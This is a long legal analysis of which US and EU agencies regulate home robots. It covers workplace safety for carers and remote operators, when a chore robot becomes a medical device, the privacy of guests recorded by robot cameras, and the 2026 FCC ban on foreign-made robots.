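In July 2025, OSHA proposed limiting the general duty clause for "inherently risky professional activities" (Federal Register, 2025), an idea that grew out of a dissent in the SeaWorld case. It does not appear to have finalised the proposal. Even if it did, the limit would not fit robots in home care well, because a carer can do the whole job without one.

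### Does OSHA's role shut CPSC out?

A clause in the Consumer Product Safety Act, 15 U.S.C. 2080, could in theory stop CPSC from acting on a robot in a home where someone works. It bars CPSC from regulating a risk from a consumer product if action under the workplace safety law "could" eliminate that risk or reduce it "to a sufficient extent". Because the test is what OSHA could achieve, a manufacturer could invoke the clause even if OSHA had done nothing.

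The maker's best argument would be that the danger to the carer is an occupational risk. OSHA could require the agency to keep its staff away from the moving robot, and that might be sufficient.

The argument fails if the risk is that the robot hits people when it turns with a load, because the child and the older woman face the same risk and OSHA can't protect them. In a 1990 letter about chemical labelling, OSHA said it had no authority over safety outside the workplace. Even if a court treated the carer's risk separately, CPSC could still require a repair to protect the residents, and a repair that made the robot check behind itself before turning would protect the carer too.

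The clause probably matters very little for a home robot. It could matter more for a model that works mostly in warehouses, where nearly everyone at risk is an employee. CPSC's public guide assigns industrial and commercial products that are not consumer products to OSHA, but this can mislead readers because OSHA regulates how employers use such products, not how manufacturers design them. If Unitree persuaded a court that its G1 was not a consumer product, neither agency might protect an enthusiast who kept one at home, because CPSC would lack jurisdiction over the robot and OSHA would have no employer to regulate.

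### The remote operator is a worker too

Someone who guides the robot from an office in California is an employee at work, even though the robot is in a home in Ohio. OSHA can require the operator's employer to deal with serious hazards in the office, which might include repetitive strain or falls while wearing a headset. If the maker hires operators through a contractor, it again matters who controls their work. A maker that dictates every step through its own software could find it hard to deny that it is their employer.

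OSHA has less influence when operators work from their own homes. Under a February 2000 directive, which OSHA enclosed with its 2001 letter on elderly care, the agency does not inspect employees' home offices. The directive is about office work such as typing and reading. Driving a robot through a headset is probably similar enough to be covered, but OSHA does not seem to have addressed it.

The Act applies only to work done in the United States and its territories. If the operator works in Manila, Philippine law governs the working conditions, and OSHA has no authority over them even though the robot is in Ohio. CPSC keeps its authority over the robot and could still demand records from an American maker, but it would have a harder time questioning the operator or a foreign contractor.

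Wherever operators sit, workplace safety law mainly protects them, not the people around the robot. A tired operator might misjudge the distance to a child, but OSHA has no general limit on shift length. Federal rules do limit truck drivers' hours, partly to protect other people on the road, but there appears to be no equivalent for people who operate robots in homes.

The law is especially awkward if a remote operator injures the agency's carer. The robot's maker employs the operator, who works elsewhere and isn't exposed to the hazard. Under OSHA's *Multi-Employer Citation Policy* (1999), OSHA can use the general duty clause only against an employer whose own staff face the hazard. OSHA could therefore cite only the agency under that clause, even though the agency had no control over the operator.

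A specific OSHA standard for robots might change this. Where several employers share a site, OSHA can cite an employer that creates a hazard in violation of a standard, even if only another company's workers are exposed. OSHA would still have to show that the maker counted as an employer at the home while its operator worked there through a robot.

### Europe draws a similar line

The European Union's main workplace safety law, Directive 89/391 of 1989, also treats agency carers differently from carers that families hire. It requires an employer to ensure workers' safety "in every aspect related to the work", but its definition of a worker excludes "domestic servants". An agency that sends carers into homes must therefore protect them, while EU countries can decide whether a family has the same duty.

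The directive requires more of the agency before an accident than the American general duty clause does. The agency must assess the risks of the job and take suitable precautions, even if no one has shown that its industry recognises the hazard. If it knows that a client has a robot, its assessment should cover the robot. Countries may reduce an employer's responsibility for unusual and unforeseeable events beyond its control, so an agency could be excused if the family had brought the robot home the night before.

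The directive still appears to exclude domestic servants, but some national laws no longer do. In 2014 the Council of the EU authorised member countries to ratify the International Labour Organization's convention on domestic workers, which recognises their right to a safe and healthy working environment. Spain ended its exclusion in 2022, and a 2024 decree requires households to assess the risks to the domestic workers they employ. Germany ratified the convention in 2013, but its main workplace safety act still excludes domestic employees in private households.

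Remote operators in the EU have more specific protection than American ones. Employers must assess display-screen workstations, plan breaks and offer eye tests. EU law also generally requires 11 hours' rest a day and limits the average working week to 48 hours, which should make dangerous fatigue less likely. An operator outside the EU would normally have only the protection of the law where they work, even while guiding a robot in Munich.

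### The carer's injured back

In event 2, the robot swings round with a load and injures the agency carer who is helping the older woman out of a chair. In the United States, OSHA has jurisdiction over the agency and CPSC over the robot. An OSHA spokesperson told the trade magazine Safety+Health that any enforcement would take place at the home care agency, so an inspector would probably start with its training records and complaints. OSHA would have six months from the carer's last exposure to the hazard to issue a citation, unless the agency had concealed the problem. If the injury put the carer in hospital, the agency would also have to report it.

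If this was the first sign of trouble, OSHA seems unlikely to issue a citation. It would have a reasonable case if the carer had already warned a supervisor and the care agency did nothing. The fine for a serious violation would be at most $16,550 under the 2025 limits, and it would not fix or remove the robot. Only CPSC could seek a recall, for instance if the robot could not detect people behind it.

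If the family had hired the carer directly, OSHA would not get involved, and of the two agencies only CPSC could act. No workplace regulator would ask why the robot was moving around during the lift, even though the injury and the fault would be the same.

In the EU, the national labour inspectorate could ask the agency for its risk assessment and order improvements. If the family employs the carer, the family's duty depends on the country. A Spanish family would have to assess the danger from the robot, while a German family would have no such duty under Germany's main workplace safety act.

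## When does a household helper become a medical device?

If the robot, rather than the carer, lifted the older woman out of her chair, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) might become responsible for it. FDA can keep some medical devices off the market until their makers show that they are safe and effective. Neither CPSC nor OSHA has that power over a home robot. Whether FDA has it depends mostly on what the maker intends the robot for, and much less on what the robot can physically do.

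### A definition based on purpose

Section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (*Definitions; generally* in the U.S. Code) defines a device as almost any machine, implement or similar article that meets one of three conditions. It is listed in an official reference work for medicines, it is intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, or it is intended "to affect the structure or any function of the body". Unlike a drug, a device must also achieve its main purpose without chemical action in the body.

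Taken literally, the last condition could cover a comfortable armchair, so much depends on how FDA decides what a product is for. The federal regulation *Meaning of intended uses* (21 CFR 801.4, eCFR) refers to the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the labelling. FDA can infer that intent from what the firm and its representatives say, including advertisements and salespeople's remarks, from the product's design, and from the circumstances in which the firm distributes it.

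Suppose two companies sell identical robots. One advertises its robot for tidying, carrying boxes and loading the dishwasher. That robot has no medical purpose, so CPSC is responsible for it. The other advertises its robot for lifting patients out of bed and giving them the right tablets at the right time. That robot is a medical device because its maker offers it to make up for the effects of illness and to carry out part of a treatment. There is some logic in this, since a family that buys a patient lift relies on the maker's claim that it can hold a patient, but either robot could drop someone.

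FDA's requirements increase with a device's risk. Makers of many simple devices only have to register them, follow manufacturing rules and report serious incidents. Riskier devices need FDA's permission before sale. The strictest route is premarket approval. More often, a maker gets 510(k) clearance by showing that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A third route, De Novo, is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. A humanoid that lifts patients might have to use it because it has no close equivalent.

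### Six tasks, from fetching water to noticing a stroke

| Task | Likely position in the US | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching a glass of water | Not a device | Anyone might want this help, and it has no medical purpose |
| Reminding someone to take pills | Possibly a device, but FDA generally leaves simple prompts alone | The robot only repeats a schedule that a person has set |
| Choosing the pill | A device if the maker offers or designs the robot for this | Selecting a medicine is part of treatment |
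| Steadying someone who uses a walker | Depends on the claim | FDA treats general mobility differently from restoring an impaired function |
| Lifting someone from bed | A device if the maker offers it for patients | FDA already regulates patient lifts |
| Noticing a stroke | A device if the maker offers or designs the robot for this | The purpose is to detect a disease |

Even a robot that fetches things can become a medical device if its maker describes it as one. FDA has a category for "daily activity assist devices", which includes adapted eating and homemaking aids with a medical purpose. A company that sold its robot as a fetching aid for people with Parkinson's disease might bring it under FDA's authority, even if a chore robot could do all the same things.

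Moving from reminding the woman to choosing her tablets matters more for safety. When the robot only reminds her to take her evening tablets, she still has to find the right box. If it picks out the tablet itself, a mistake by its camera or model will give her the wrong dose unless she notices. FDA already regulates home systems that store a patient's prescribed medicines and release them when they are due.

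NEO's strength does not determine whether it is a patient lift, because the same strength is useful for moving a sofa. FDA could consider the robot's design, but a sling attachment or a grip that engineers had tested on people would matter more than its strength.

### Health claims that FDA leaves alone

FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a nonbinding policy issued on 6 January, covers products that relate to health but have little to do with medicine. If such a product meets two criteria, FDA does not intend to examine whether it is a device, or to enforce its device rules if it is.

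First, the maker must intend the product only for general wellness, such as fitness, sleep or relaxation. The maker may mention some chronic diseases, but only to explain how a healthy lifestyle might reduce their risk or help people live with them. Second, the product must be low risk, so it can't be invasive or implanted, or use technology that might endanger people if it lacked specific regulatory controls. FDA also advises makers to consider whether it actively regulates products of the same type.

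A robot sold purely for chores has no health purpose, so it doesn't need this policy unless its maker adds health claims. A companion robot that helps people relax could pass the first test, but one that treats an anxiety disorder could not. FDA also accepts claims about improving general mobility and gives beach wheelchairs as an example of acceptable help with recreation, but it excludes a prosthetic that enables amputees to walk.

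Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) explains that Congress has removed software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle from the definition of a device, while other wellness products depend on FDA's decision not to enforce its rules. A robot's spoken encouragement to take a walk would therefore be outside FDA's authority. If the robot also held the user's arm on the walk, its maker would need FDA to choose not to enforce the rules. FDA might not agree, because a robot that could fall is hard to describe as low risk.

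The policy is least helpful for emergencies. A wellness product may suggest that a medical evaluation could be useful, but it may not name a disease or call a reading abnormal. In a suspected stroke, the family needs to be told what may be happening and to call an ambulance, and a robot designed to tell them that would be a device. A robot that only reported that someone was on the floor and not answering would have a better chance of staying outside FDA's authority, since any visitor could see the same thing.

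A wellness product could be a device that CPSC cannot recall under the Consumer Product Safety Act and that FDA has chosen not to regulate, although FDA notes that CPSC may retain authority over some devices under other laws. FDA could reverse its decision, but only after someone had been injured.

### One medical skill among many

A home robot that lifts patients will probably also do chores such as folding laundry. Under FDA's *Multiple Function Device Products* (2020), the agency reviews the medical function of such a product and considers the other functions only for their effect on it. In one of the document's examples, a phone app checks photographs of moles for skin cancer. FDA reviews the app, but it also wants evidence that the phone's camera is good enough, because a poor picture could lead to a misdiagnosis.

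FDA would review how the robot lifts patients, but not how well it folds laundry. It could still ask whether housework wears out the tendons the robot uses to hold a patient, or whether a demanding chore slows its computer during a lift. FDA also expects makers to assume that an attacker might use a non-medical function to interfere with the medical one, so a security flaw in the robot's music player could matter.

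FDA asks makers to separate a product's medical function from its other functions as far as possible, for instance by keeping their code and data apart. This is difficult for a robot such as NEO, whose model uses the same parameters for many tasks. FDA accepts that separation is not always possible, but the maker must then explain the connections and control the risks they create. A maker could train a separate model for lifting people and put an independent limit on its force, but the medical and other functions would still share the robot's motors, cameras and legs.

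Updates to the housework functions need attention for the same reason. If further training on handling towels could significantly affect how the robot lifts a patient, the maker may need to make a new submission to FDA before releasing the update.

This approach leaves some doubt about which agency is responsible when a robot with a medical function does housework. FDA regulates by function, but the Consumer Product Safety Act excludes "devices" without mentioning functions. If a robot with an authorised patient-lifting skill fell on a child while carrying laundry, its maker could tell CPSC that the robot was a device and tell FDA that carrying laundry was not a medical function. CPSC could reply that the lifting skill was the device and the robot only its platform, since FDA does not regulate a general-purpose computer just because it runs a medical app. That argument is weaker for a robot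 than for a phone, because the robot's arms do the lifting. FDA would still have good reason to investigate the fall, because the robot presumably uses the same balance system when it holds a patient.

### Can FDA approve a robot's updates in advance?

Filing a new submission for every significant update would be slow for a product that changes every few weeks. In December 2022, Congress gave FDA clear authority to approve changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), a transcript of an earlier edition of the agency's advice, explains that the maker submits the plan with its application and can then make the changes described in it without a new submission. Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* summarises the current edition, from August 2025, which keeps this arrangement.

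In a predetermined change control plan, the maker describes the changes, sets out how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks, including their combined effect. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, an FDA webinar (Paulsen, Jacobs and Adebowale, 2025), gives the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its plan allowed the maker to speed up detection if accuracy stayed above a set level. The maker retrained the software, made it 20% faster and found that it performed as well as before, so no new submission was needed. Using the system with a different dose of the imaging drug did require a new submission, because the plan did not mention that change.

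Ingold calls these plans a "directly transferable model" for home robots. That seems too optimistic, although replacing a robot's entire AI model is not the main obstacle. Retraining an imaging system can also change every parameter, and FDA is concerned with whether the retrained system passes the agreed tests.

Those tests are harder to design for a robot. A maker can run new imaging software on stored pictures and compare the answers, but a robot's movements change what its cameras see next, so the maker can't fully test it on recordings. Physical trials are possible for a single skill. To be 95% confident that the robot drops people in fewer than one lift in 1,000, a maker would need about 3,000 test lifts without a drop. At five minutes each, ten robots lifting dummies could finish in 25 hours. But the result would apply only to the beds and body shapes in the test, and the maker would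 have to repeat the trials after each new model.

A bigger problem is that customers expect updates to add skills. Paulsen and colleagues advised makers to include only a limited number of specific changes in a plan, all within the device's intended use. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) found some flexibility over indications, the conditions and patients for which a maker offers a device, but not over the intended use. In RAPS's *FDA official discusses use cases, limits*, Paulsen said some companies "shoot for the moon and go a little too big". A plan could cover smoother lifting, but it could hardly cover new skills that the maker has not yet specified.

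FDA also had little experience with devices that keep learning by themselves when it developed change control plans. Healthcare Dive reported that, as of November 2024, FDA had authorised such plans but no adaptive AI devices. Manufacturers must include a plan in their application for permission to sell a device. Chore robots don't need such permission, so Congress would have to create a premarket approval system for them before it could use these plans.

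### When customers use a chore robot for care

Suppose a maker says its robot is for chores and that nobody should use it for medical care. But the maker's remote operators keep seeing customers use the robot to help frail relatives out of bed. A year later, the maker releases an update that makes the robot better at this.

The disclaimer is evidence of the maker's intent, but FDA does not have to accept it. In the Federal Register (2021), FDA rejected the argument that only promotional claims can show intent. It cited a 1976 congressional report that allowed the government to consider how people use a product. The Supreme Court has not settled the issue. In a 2000 tobacco case, four dissenting justices agreed with FDA, but the majority declined to rule on the question.

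In deciding a product's intended use under 21 CFR 801.4, FDA can also consider the maker's knowledge that people use it for a purpose the maker does not advertise. Knowing that health care providers use a device in a new way is not enough by itself to make that an intended use, but this protection covers only devices that FDA has already authorised or exempted from 510(k) clearance. It does not cover a household robot that has never been through FDA, nor a daughter's use of the robot to lift her mother, because she is not acting as a health care provider.

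There is a reasonable case for giving a manufacturer's knowledge less weight. The Washington Legal Foundation (2022) argued that FDA must look beyond a company's awareness of unapproved uses, and Reed Smith's *FDA clarifies evidence and knowledge requirements in intended use final rule* notes that the agency deleted an older passage about what manufacturers know. Both mainly concern products that already have an approved use, so they help a robot maker only indirectly. The practical objection is stronger, because if knowledge were enough, any company that knew disabled people used its sturdy armchairs to pull themselves up would be selling a medical device. FDA would probably want further evidence before it acted against the robot.

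The update could provide that evidence. Sidley's *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use Could Affect Consumer Products* (2021) lists internal documents, consumers' intentions and a product's "well-known uses and abuses" among the things FDA may consider. If engineers trained the new skill on people with weak legs, or judged it by how gently the robot lifted them, repeating the disclaimer would not help the maker much. An update that taught the robot to steady any heavy load would be harder to classify, because it would also help with moving furniture. It would matter whether the maker would have built the skill if no customer had used the robot for care.

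Robots already in people's homes could be affected too, since under the regulation a product's intended uses may change after its maker first sells it. If an independent developer published the lifting skill, the developer would probably be responsible for its labelling. eCFR's *Medical devices; adequate directions for use* requires directions that allow an ordinary person to use a device safely for its intended purposes, so a warning never to lift anyone would not be enough. For a lifting skill, the directions would presumably have to cover the person's weight, the type of bed and what to do if the robot stopped halfway.

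### Europe gives more weight to the maker's words

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 also classifies products by purpose. It defines "intended purpose" by what the maker says on the label, in the instructions, in promotional or sales material, and in the clinical evaluation. The definition does not mention what the maker knows about its customers.

The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach in 2012, under the previous law, in a case about a system for recording brain activity. Its maker, BioSemi, did not intend it for medical use. The court held that such a product is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose.

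In the example above, the regulation would therefore probably not cover the robot while the maker merely knew about the lifting. It would cover the robot after the update if the instructions or advertisements explained how to lift a disabled person. If the maker released the skill without comment and repeated its disclaimer, European authorities would have a weaker case than the FDA, though they could still argue that the maker's other material contradicted the disclaimer.

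European law is stricter about help that a maker openly advertises. Its definition of a medical device expressly includes products intended to compensate for an injury or disability, while the American definition does not mention disability. A maker that advertised its robot as a way for disabled people to stand up would have difficulty arguing in Europe that this was a household convenience.

In 2017 the Court of Justice ruled that software for checking a patient's prescriptions for dangerous combinations and excessive doses was a medical device, even though it did not act on the body. Where a program had both medical and non-medical modules, only the medical ones were devices. As in the United States, that division suits software better than a robot whose skills share the same model and arms.

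### The wrong pill

In event 3, the older woman asks for her evening tablet, and the robot brings the wrong pill, which she swallows. If the maker made no medical claims, the robot is probably still CPSC's responsibility in the United States. The robot in effect chose a medicine, because it had to work out which tablet she meant, but one such choice does not show that the maker intended it to manage her medication.

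CPSC might hesitate to act because the pill caused the harm and the woman swallowed it herself. But picking up the wrong object is part of the robot's operation, and CPSC could reasonably investigate if the camera often confused similar bottles. FDA regulates the pill, but nothing was wrong with it. The agency's rules for products that combine a drug and a device would not apply either, because the robot's maker supplied no drug.

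FDA would have much stronger grounds to take the case if the maker had promised that customers would never miss a dose, or had trained the robot to read prescription labels. The agency could then treat the robot, or at least its medication skill, as an unauthorised device. In the EU, the authorities for medical devices would become responsible if the maker offered help with managing tablets in its instructions or advertising. Otherwise, the authorities for ordinary products would be responsible.

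These rules give makers a bad incentive. The obvious safeguard is for the robot to read the label, compare it with the woman's prescription and refuse to hand over the wrong pill. But that check would be evidence that the maker intended the robot to manage medication, so a cautious company might prefer a robot that treats a pill bottle like any other object. The company could instead make the robot refuse to carry medicines, but then the woman would have to fetch her own tablets and might fall on the way.

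## Who protects people from what the robot sees, hears and sends?

A robot that always brings the right pill can still film everyone in the room. 1X's NEO robot has two cameras, four microphones, and wifi, Bluetooth and 5G connections. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the states police what a maker does with the recordings, while in the EU national data protection authorities do. The owner has accepted the maker's terms but guests and carers have not, so it matters whether a law protects everyone on camera or only the customer.

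### What 1X promises about its operators

1X's formal documents from NEO's launch contain almost nothing about the robot's cameras. 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025), dated the day before orders opened, covers website visits, payments, cookies and job applications. It does not mention video from the robot, remote operators, blurred faces or rooms the robot must stay out of. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) require the customer to consent to that policy and define "you" as the individual placing the order. Customers must accept separate terms of sale before they get a robot, which may cover more.

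1X's more specific promises appear in its answers to common questions and in press reports. According to TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*, 1X promises not to sell the data or use it to profile the owner, and lets owners opt out of helping to improve NEO. The promised face blurring is reportedly for people who don't want to appear, and owners can keep remote operators out of bedrooms and bathrooms.

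It is less clear whether the owner must consent to each remote session. 1X's order page describes sessions "at scheduled times", and press reports mention time windows in which operators may take over. Remote access needs the user's permission, according to YugaTech, but one approval might cover many sessions. An owner who approves each session knows when a stranger is looking, whereas standing permission for every weekday morning would cover the carer's entire visit in the example household.

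Software can blur every face by detecting faces, but to blur only the people who have objected, it has to recognise them. That may mean storing face scans of people who wanted to stay off camera. Blurring faces also doesn't hide a voice, an undressed body or a letter on the table.

1X makes all these promises to the owner. A guest's only warning is the coloured light in the robot's ears, and she may not know what it means.

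### American law protects guests unevenly

Five American laws seem most likely to matter to someone who never accepted the maker's terms:

| Law | Who can enforce it against the maker | What a guest or carer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission Act | The FTC | She can complain but cannot sue |
| Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule | The FTC and state attorneys general | A parent's consent comes first, if the rule applies |
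| California Consumer Privacy Act | The state's privacy agency and attorney general | She can ask for her data and have it deleted |
| California Invasion of Privacy Act | Prosecutors and the person recorded | She can sue over a secret recording of a private conversation |
| Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act | The person scanned | She can sue if the maker scans her face without written consent |

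The FTC Act prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if a claim or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. If 1X promised to blur faces and its operators saw them clearly, the FTC would have a straightforward case. 1X's pre-order terms describe its product information as a general illustration, not a representation, but fine print is seldom a defense for misleading advertising.

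If a maker promised little, the FTC would have few broken promises to act on and would have to show instead that the maker's conduct was unfair, meaning that it caused or was likely to cause substantial injury which consumers could not reasonably avoid and which the benefits did not outweigh. This test suits guests rather well, because a guest who doesn't know that anyone is watching can't read the terms or cancel the session as an owner can.

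The FTC has applied this reasoning to rented machines. In 2012 it acted against DesignerWare, whose software helped shops recover rented laptops from customers who had stopped paying. The software could secretly switch on the webcam, and the FTC said it photographed whoever was in view, including children and people who were not fully dressed. DesignerWare and seven rental companies settled and agreed to stop the spying. A robot maker that still owned its machines would struggle to argue that ownership entitled it to spy on customers in their homes.

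### Two cases that began with household cameras

The FTC's 2023 action against Ring, Amazon's doorbell and home camera company, is probably the closest precedent for remote operators. According to the FTC, Ring once let every employee, and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine, watch any customer's videos. In 2017 one employee viewed thousands of recordings from at least 81 women, some from bedrooms and bathrooms. When a colleague reported him, a supervisor at first thought it was normal for an engineer to look at so many accounts. The FTC also blamed Ring's weak security for break-ins to the accounts of about 55,000 American customers. Some intruders used the cameras' speakers to threaten people in their homes.

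Ring settled for $5.8 million without admitting the allegations. It had to set up a privacy and security programme and delete certain old recordings, along with any algorithms it had developed from them. Having to delete algorithms could hurt a robot maker far more than the money. NEO's tasks share one set of parameters, so 1X couldn't simply remove what the model had learned from unlawful videos.

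The FTC sent the money to 117,044 Ring customers, about $48 each. A woman the employee watched in a friend's bathroom would have received nothing unless she was also a customer. The agency usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, only for breaking a settlement order afterward.

In the second case, MIT Technology Review reported in December 2022 that private images from test versions of iRobot's Roomba robot vacuum had ended up on social media. One showed a woman on the toilet and another a child lying on a hallway floor. iRobot had sent the images to Scale AI, which pays people to label what is in a picture so that software can learn from it. Workers in Venezuela then shared the images in online groups.

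iRobot replied that these were modified robots which it had never sold. The people who had them in their homes were employees or paid testers who had agreed in writing to send video, and the robots carried a sticker saying that they were recording. The company said it was ending its relationship with the service provider responsible for the leak. No regulator appears to have penalised either company. Some testers later told the magazine that they had not understood that people, and not only computers, would see the pictures.

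Household robots with arms would face the same problem. Even if 1X never used a remote operator, people might still have to look at recordings to train or check its models, and those people might work for a contractor the customer has never heard of.

### When the robot records a child

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule requires an online service to get a parent's verifiable consent before it collects personal information from a child under 13, including video and sound recordings of the child. The rule covers only services aimed at children and companies that actually know they are collecting a child's data. In an article for CLM, an association for insurance claims and litigation professionals, the lawyer Ian Stewart reads it too broadly, as a general duty to get consent before passively recording children.

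A housekeeping robot aimed at adults might therefore fall outside the rule at first. That could change once the owner entered a child's name and age in the app, or perhaps once an operator saw a toddler on the screen. The child's own parent would have to consent, so the example family could not do so for a neighbour's son who came to play.

Unlike the general ban on unfair practices, this rule allows fines for a first violation. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million over its retention of children's voice recordings and other data from Alexa, its voice assistant. In 2025 the government acted against Apitor, a Chinese maker of robot toys whose app let another company collect children's locations. Apitor agreed to a $500,000 penalty, which the government suspended because the company could not pay.

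### What changes at the state line

The California Consumer Privacy Act defines a consumer as any state resident, even one who has bought nothing. A guest or carer who lives in California can therefore ask the robot's maker what information it holds about her and tell it to delete what it collected from her. The maker must also give notice before or when it collects information, which is difficult when a robot meets strangers at the front door. The law covers only businesses above certain thresholds, mainly annual revenue of about $26.6 million, so a young company could be exempt.

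A person without an account may find it difficult to use these rights. The maker has to check that she is the person in the video, and it might reasonably want a photograph of her face to do so. She can sue under this act only over certain data breaches.

California's older Invasion of Privacy Act may be more useful to the guest because it generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent before someone records it, so the owner's consent alone is not enough. The act allows damages of $5,000 per violation.

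Illinois law requires a company to get a person's written consent before collecting a voiceprint or a scan of their face geometry. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Stewart notes that journalists and voice actors filed nine class actions over voiceprints against large technology companies in May 2026, and argues that the reasoning in those cases extends to robots that scan faces and analyse how people walk. He is probably right about faces, but the law does not list a person's walk among the identifiers it protects, and it excludes ordinary photographs.

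Courts have let people sue under the Illinois act over photographs that somebody else uploaded. But in 2024 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by a man who had never used Facebook. Facebook had turned faces in uploaded photographs into numerical signatures, and the court found that the company could not identify non-users from them. Under that ruling, a robot that finds a guest's face only to blur it would probably be safe, but one that recognises her on her second visit would not be.

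The same guest could therefore have a strong claim in Chicago and a weak one in a state with no comparable law. Stewart counts about 20 state privacy frameworks, and few of them let individuals sue. The guest might also have an ordinary civil claim for invasion of privacy, if she found out about the recording.

### In Europe the guest has rights from the start

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects anyone whose personal data a company handles, including people who aren't its customers. Most duties fall on the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to use the data. A maker that stores video from the robot to train its model is a controller because it uses the video for its own purposes. It might argue that it only follows the family's instructions during a booked session, but that would be hard to defend if it chose what the operators saw and how long it kept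 the recordings.

The GDPR usually exempts the family, because it does not apply to a person's "purely personal or household activity". The EU's Court of Justice limited that exemption in 2014, under the previous law. František Ryneš, a Czech man, had put a camera on his house after someone repeatedly broke his windows. It filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the door of the house opposite. When someone broke the windows again, he gave the recording to the police, and one of the suspects complained. The court held that a camera covering public space, even partly, was not a purely household matter, but that protecting one's property could still be a lawful reason to film.

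A family that uses its robot only indoors should normally be covered by the household exemption in data protection law. If the robot records people in the street while taking out the rubbish, the family could become responsible for that recording. Publishing a clip of a guest online would also fall outside the exemption. It is less clear whether the exemption covers using the robot to check on a carer. The filming takes place in a private home, but supervising someone's paid work is not obviously a household activity.

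The GDPR's household exemption covers only individuals. According to its preamble, the regulation still applies to controllers and processors that provide the means for household activities, so a robot's maker cannot rely on its customers' exemption.

A maker also needs a legal basis for each use of the data. Its contract with the family can't be the basis for using a guest's data, because the guest isn't a party to it. The guest hasn't given consent either, and a carer sent by an agency may not feel free to refuse. That usually leaves the maker's legitimate interests, weighed against the rights of the person on camera. Those interests could justify briefly using a guest's image so that the robot doesn't walk into her, but it is much harder to see how they would justify letting a stranger watch her without telling her.

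A guest recorded by a robot in Europe can demand a copy of the recording, object to its use, complain to an authority and claim compensation. Authorities can order a company to stop using the data and can fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### Which data protection authority takes the lead?

If the maker has its main European office in another EU country, that country's authority leads the case. A guest in Madrid could complain to the Spanish authority about an Irish maker, but the Irish authority would lead the investigation and send the Spanish authority a draft decision for comment.

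A maker without an office in the EU must normally appoint a representative there, but this does not give it a lead authority. Each national authority can act on its own territory, so the maker might face several investigations at once. 1X could also lack a lead authority, even though it began in Norway, which applies the GDPR. In 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, decided that a European head office counts as the main establishment only if it makes the decisions about the data and has the power to carry them out. If 1X makes those decisions in California, a Norwegian office would not bring its cases under one authority.

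The rules also apply when someone outside the EU can see the video. If the maker hires a contractor in Manila to operate robots in Munich, the contractor's access to the video counts as a transfer of personal data out of the EU, and the maker needs contractual or other safeguards. European authorities would still pursue the maker rather than the contractor.

### The American ban on foreign-made robots

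Privacy law mostly concerns what the maker does with recordings. When an outsider breaks into a robot, the issue is whether the product was secure enough to sell. The most dramatic American measure on product security came from the radio regulator.

On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC, 2026) added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its list of equipment that poses an unacceptable risk to national security. New models of these robots can't get the authorisation that most electronic devices need before anyone may import or sell them in the United States. The FCC acted on a finding by national security agencies that outsiders could take control of such robots remotely or use them to spy on Americans. Only the Department of War can grant exemptions.

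Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) explains that the ban covers household robots over 4.4 pounds (2 kg). It exempts a robot made in the United States if American components account for more than 65% of its total component cost, or 75% from 2029. An American brand alone doesn't exempt a robot, so NEO would have to pass the same test as any other new model, and the result would depend on where 1X buys its parts.

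K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) notes that the agencies cited specific security incidents as evidence of the danger, and one flaw found in 2026 had exposed camera feeds and maps from thousands of household robots. But the ban depends on where a robot comes from, so a poorly secured American robot can go on sale while a well-protected Swedish one needs an exemption.

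Economic policy also played a part. Applicants for an exemption must describe how many people they will hire and how much they will invest in American production. An analyst quoted in *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (Chan, 2026) expected the ban to protect American developers from price competition. China's foreign ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security.

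*FCC Grants First Robotics Ban Exemption to a Robomower Company* (Davis, 2026) reported that the first exemption for robots went to four lawn mower platforms from the Swedish company Husqvarna. By 30 October, 13 robot makers had exemptions, mostly for industrial and logistics machines, according to *US-Saugroboter-Bann* (Schock, 2026).

The ban may affect families less than it first appears. The FCC (2026) confirmed in a fact sheet that the ban does not affect robots people already own, and that shops can keep selling models authorised earlier. Until at least 1 January 2029, those robots can also receive software updates that reduce harm to consumers. An update that only added a skill, such as ironing, may not qualify. The ban also excludes products that FDA regulates as medical devices, so if a foreign maker advertised its robot for lifting patients, the robot might come off the FCC's list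 and have to meet FDA's requirements instead.

No American agency has to approve the security of an ordinary home robot before sale. The FTC can act afterwards if the robot's security was worse than the maker claimed, or so poor that it was unfair. It did so in 2013 against TRENDnet, after intruders posted live feeds from nearly 700 of its cameras. California also requires makers of connected devices to include reasonable security features, but only government lawyers can enforce that law.

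### Europe makes security a condition of sale

The EU treats poor security as a fault in the product. Since 1 August 2025, internet-connected radio equipment has had to protect networks, personal data and users' money before it can be sold in the EU, wherever it was made. That includes robots with wifi. National market surveillance authorities, such as Germany's Federal Network Agency, enforce the rules and can order a maker to fix an insecure robot or take it off the market.

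The Cyber Resilience Act will go much further when its main duties take effect in December 2027. A maker will have to assess the risks, sell the robot without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings, control who can access it, and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. The Act also covers remote services that the maker designs and the product needs to work, so it would cover weaknesses in the system that connects operators to the robot. Osborne Clarke's *The regulation of consumer robotics* (2026) puts the maximum fine at 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover. Since September 2026, makers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting.

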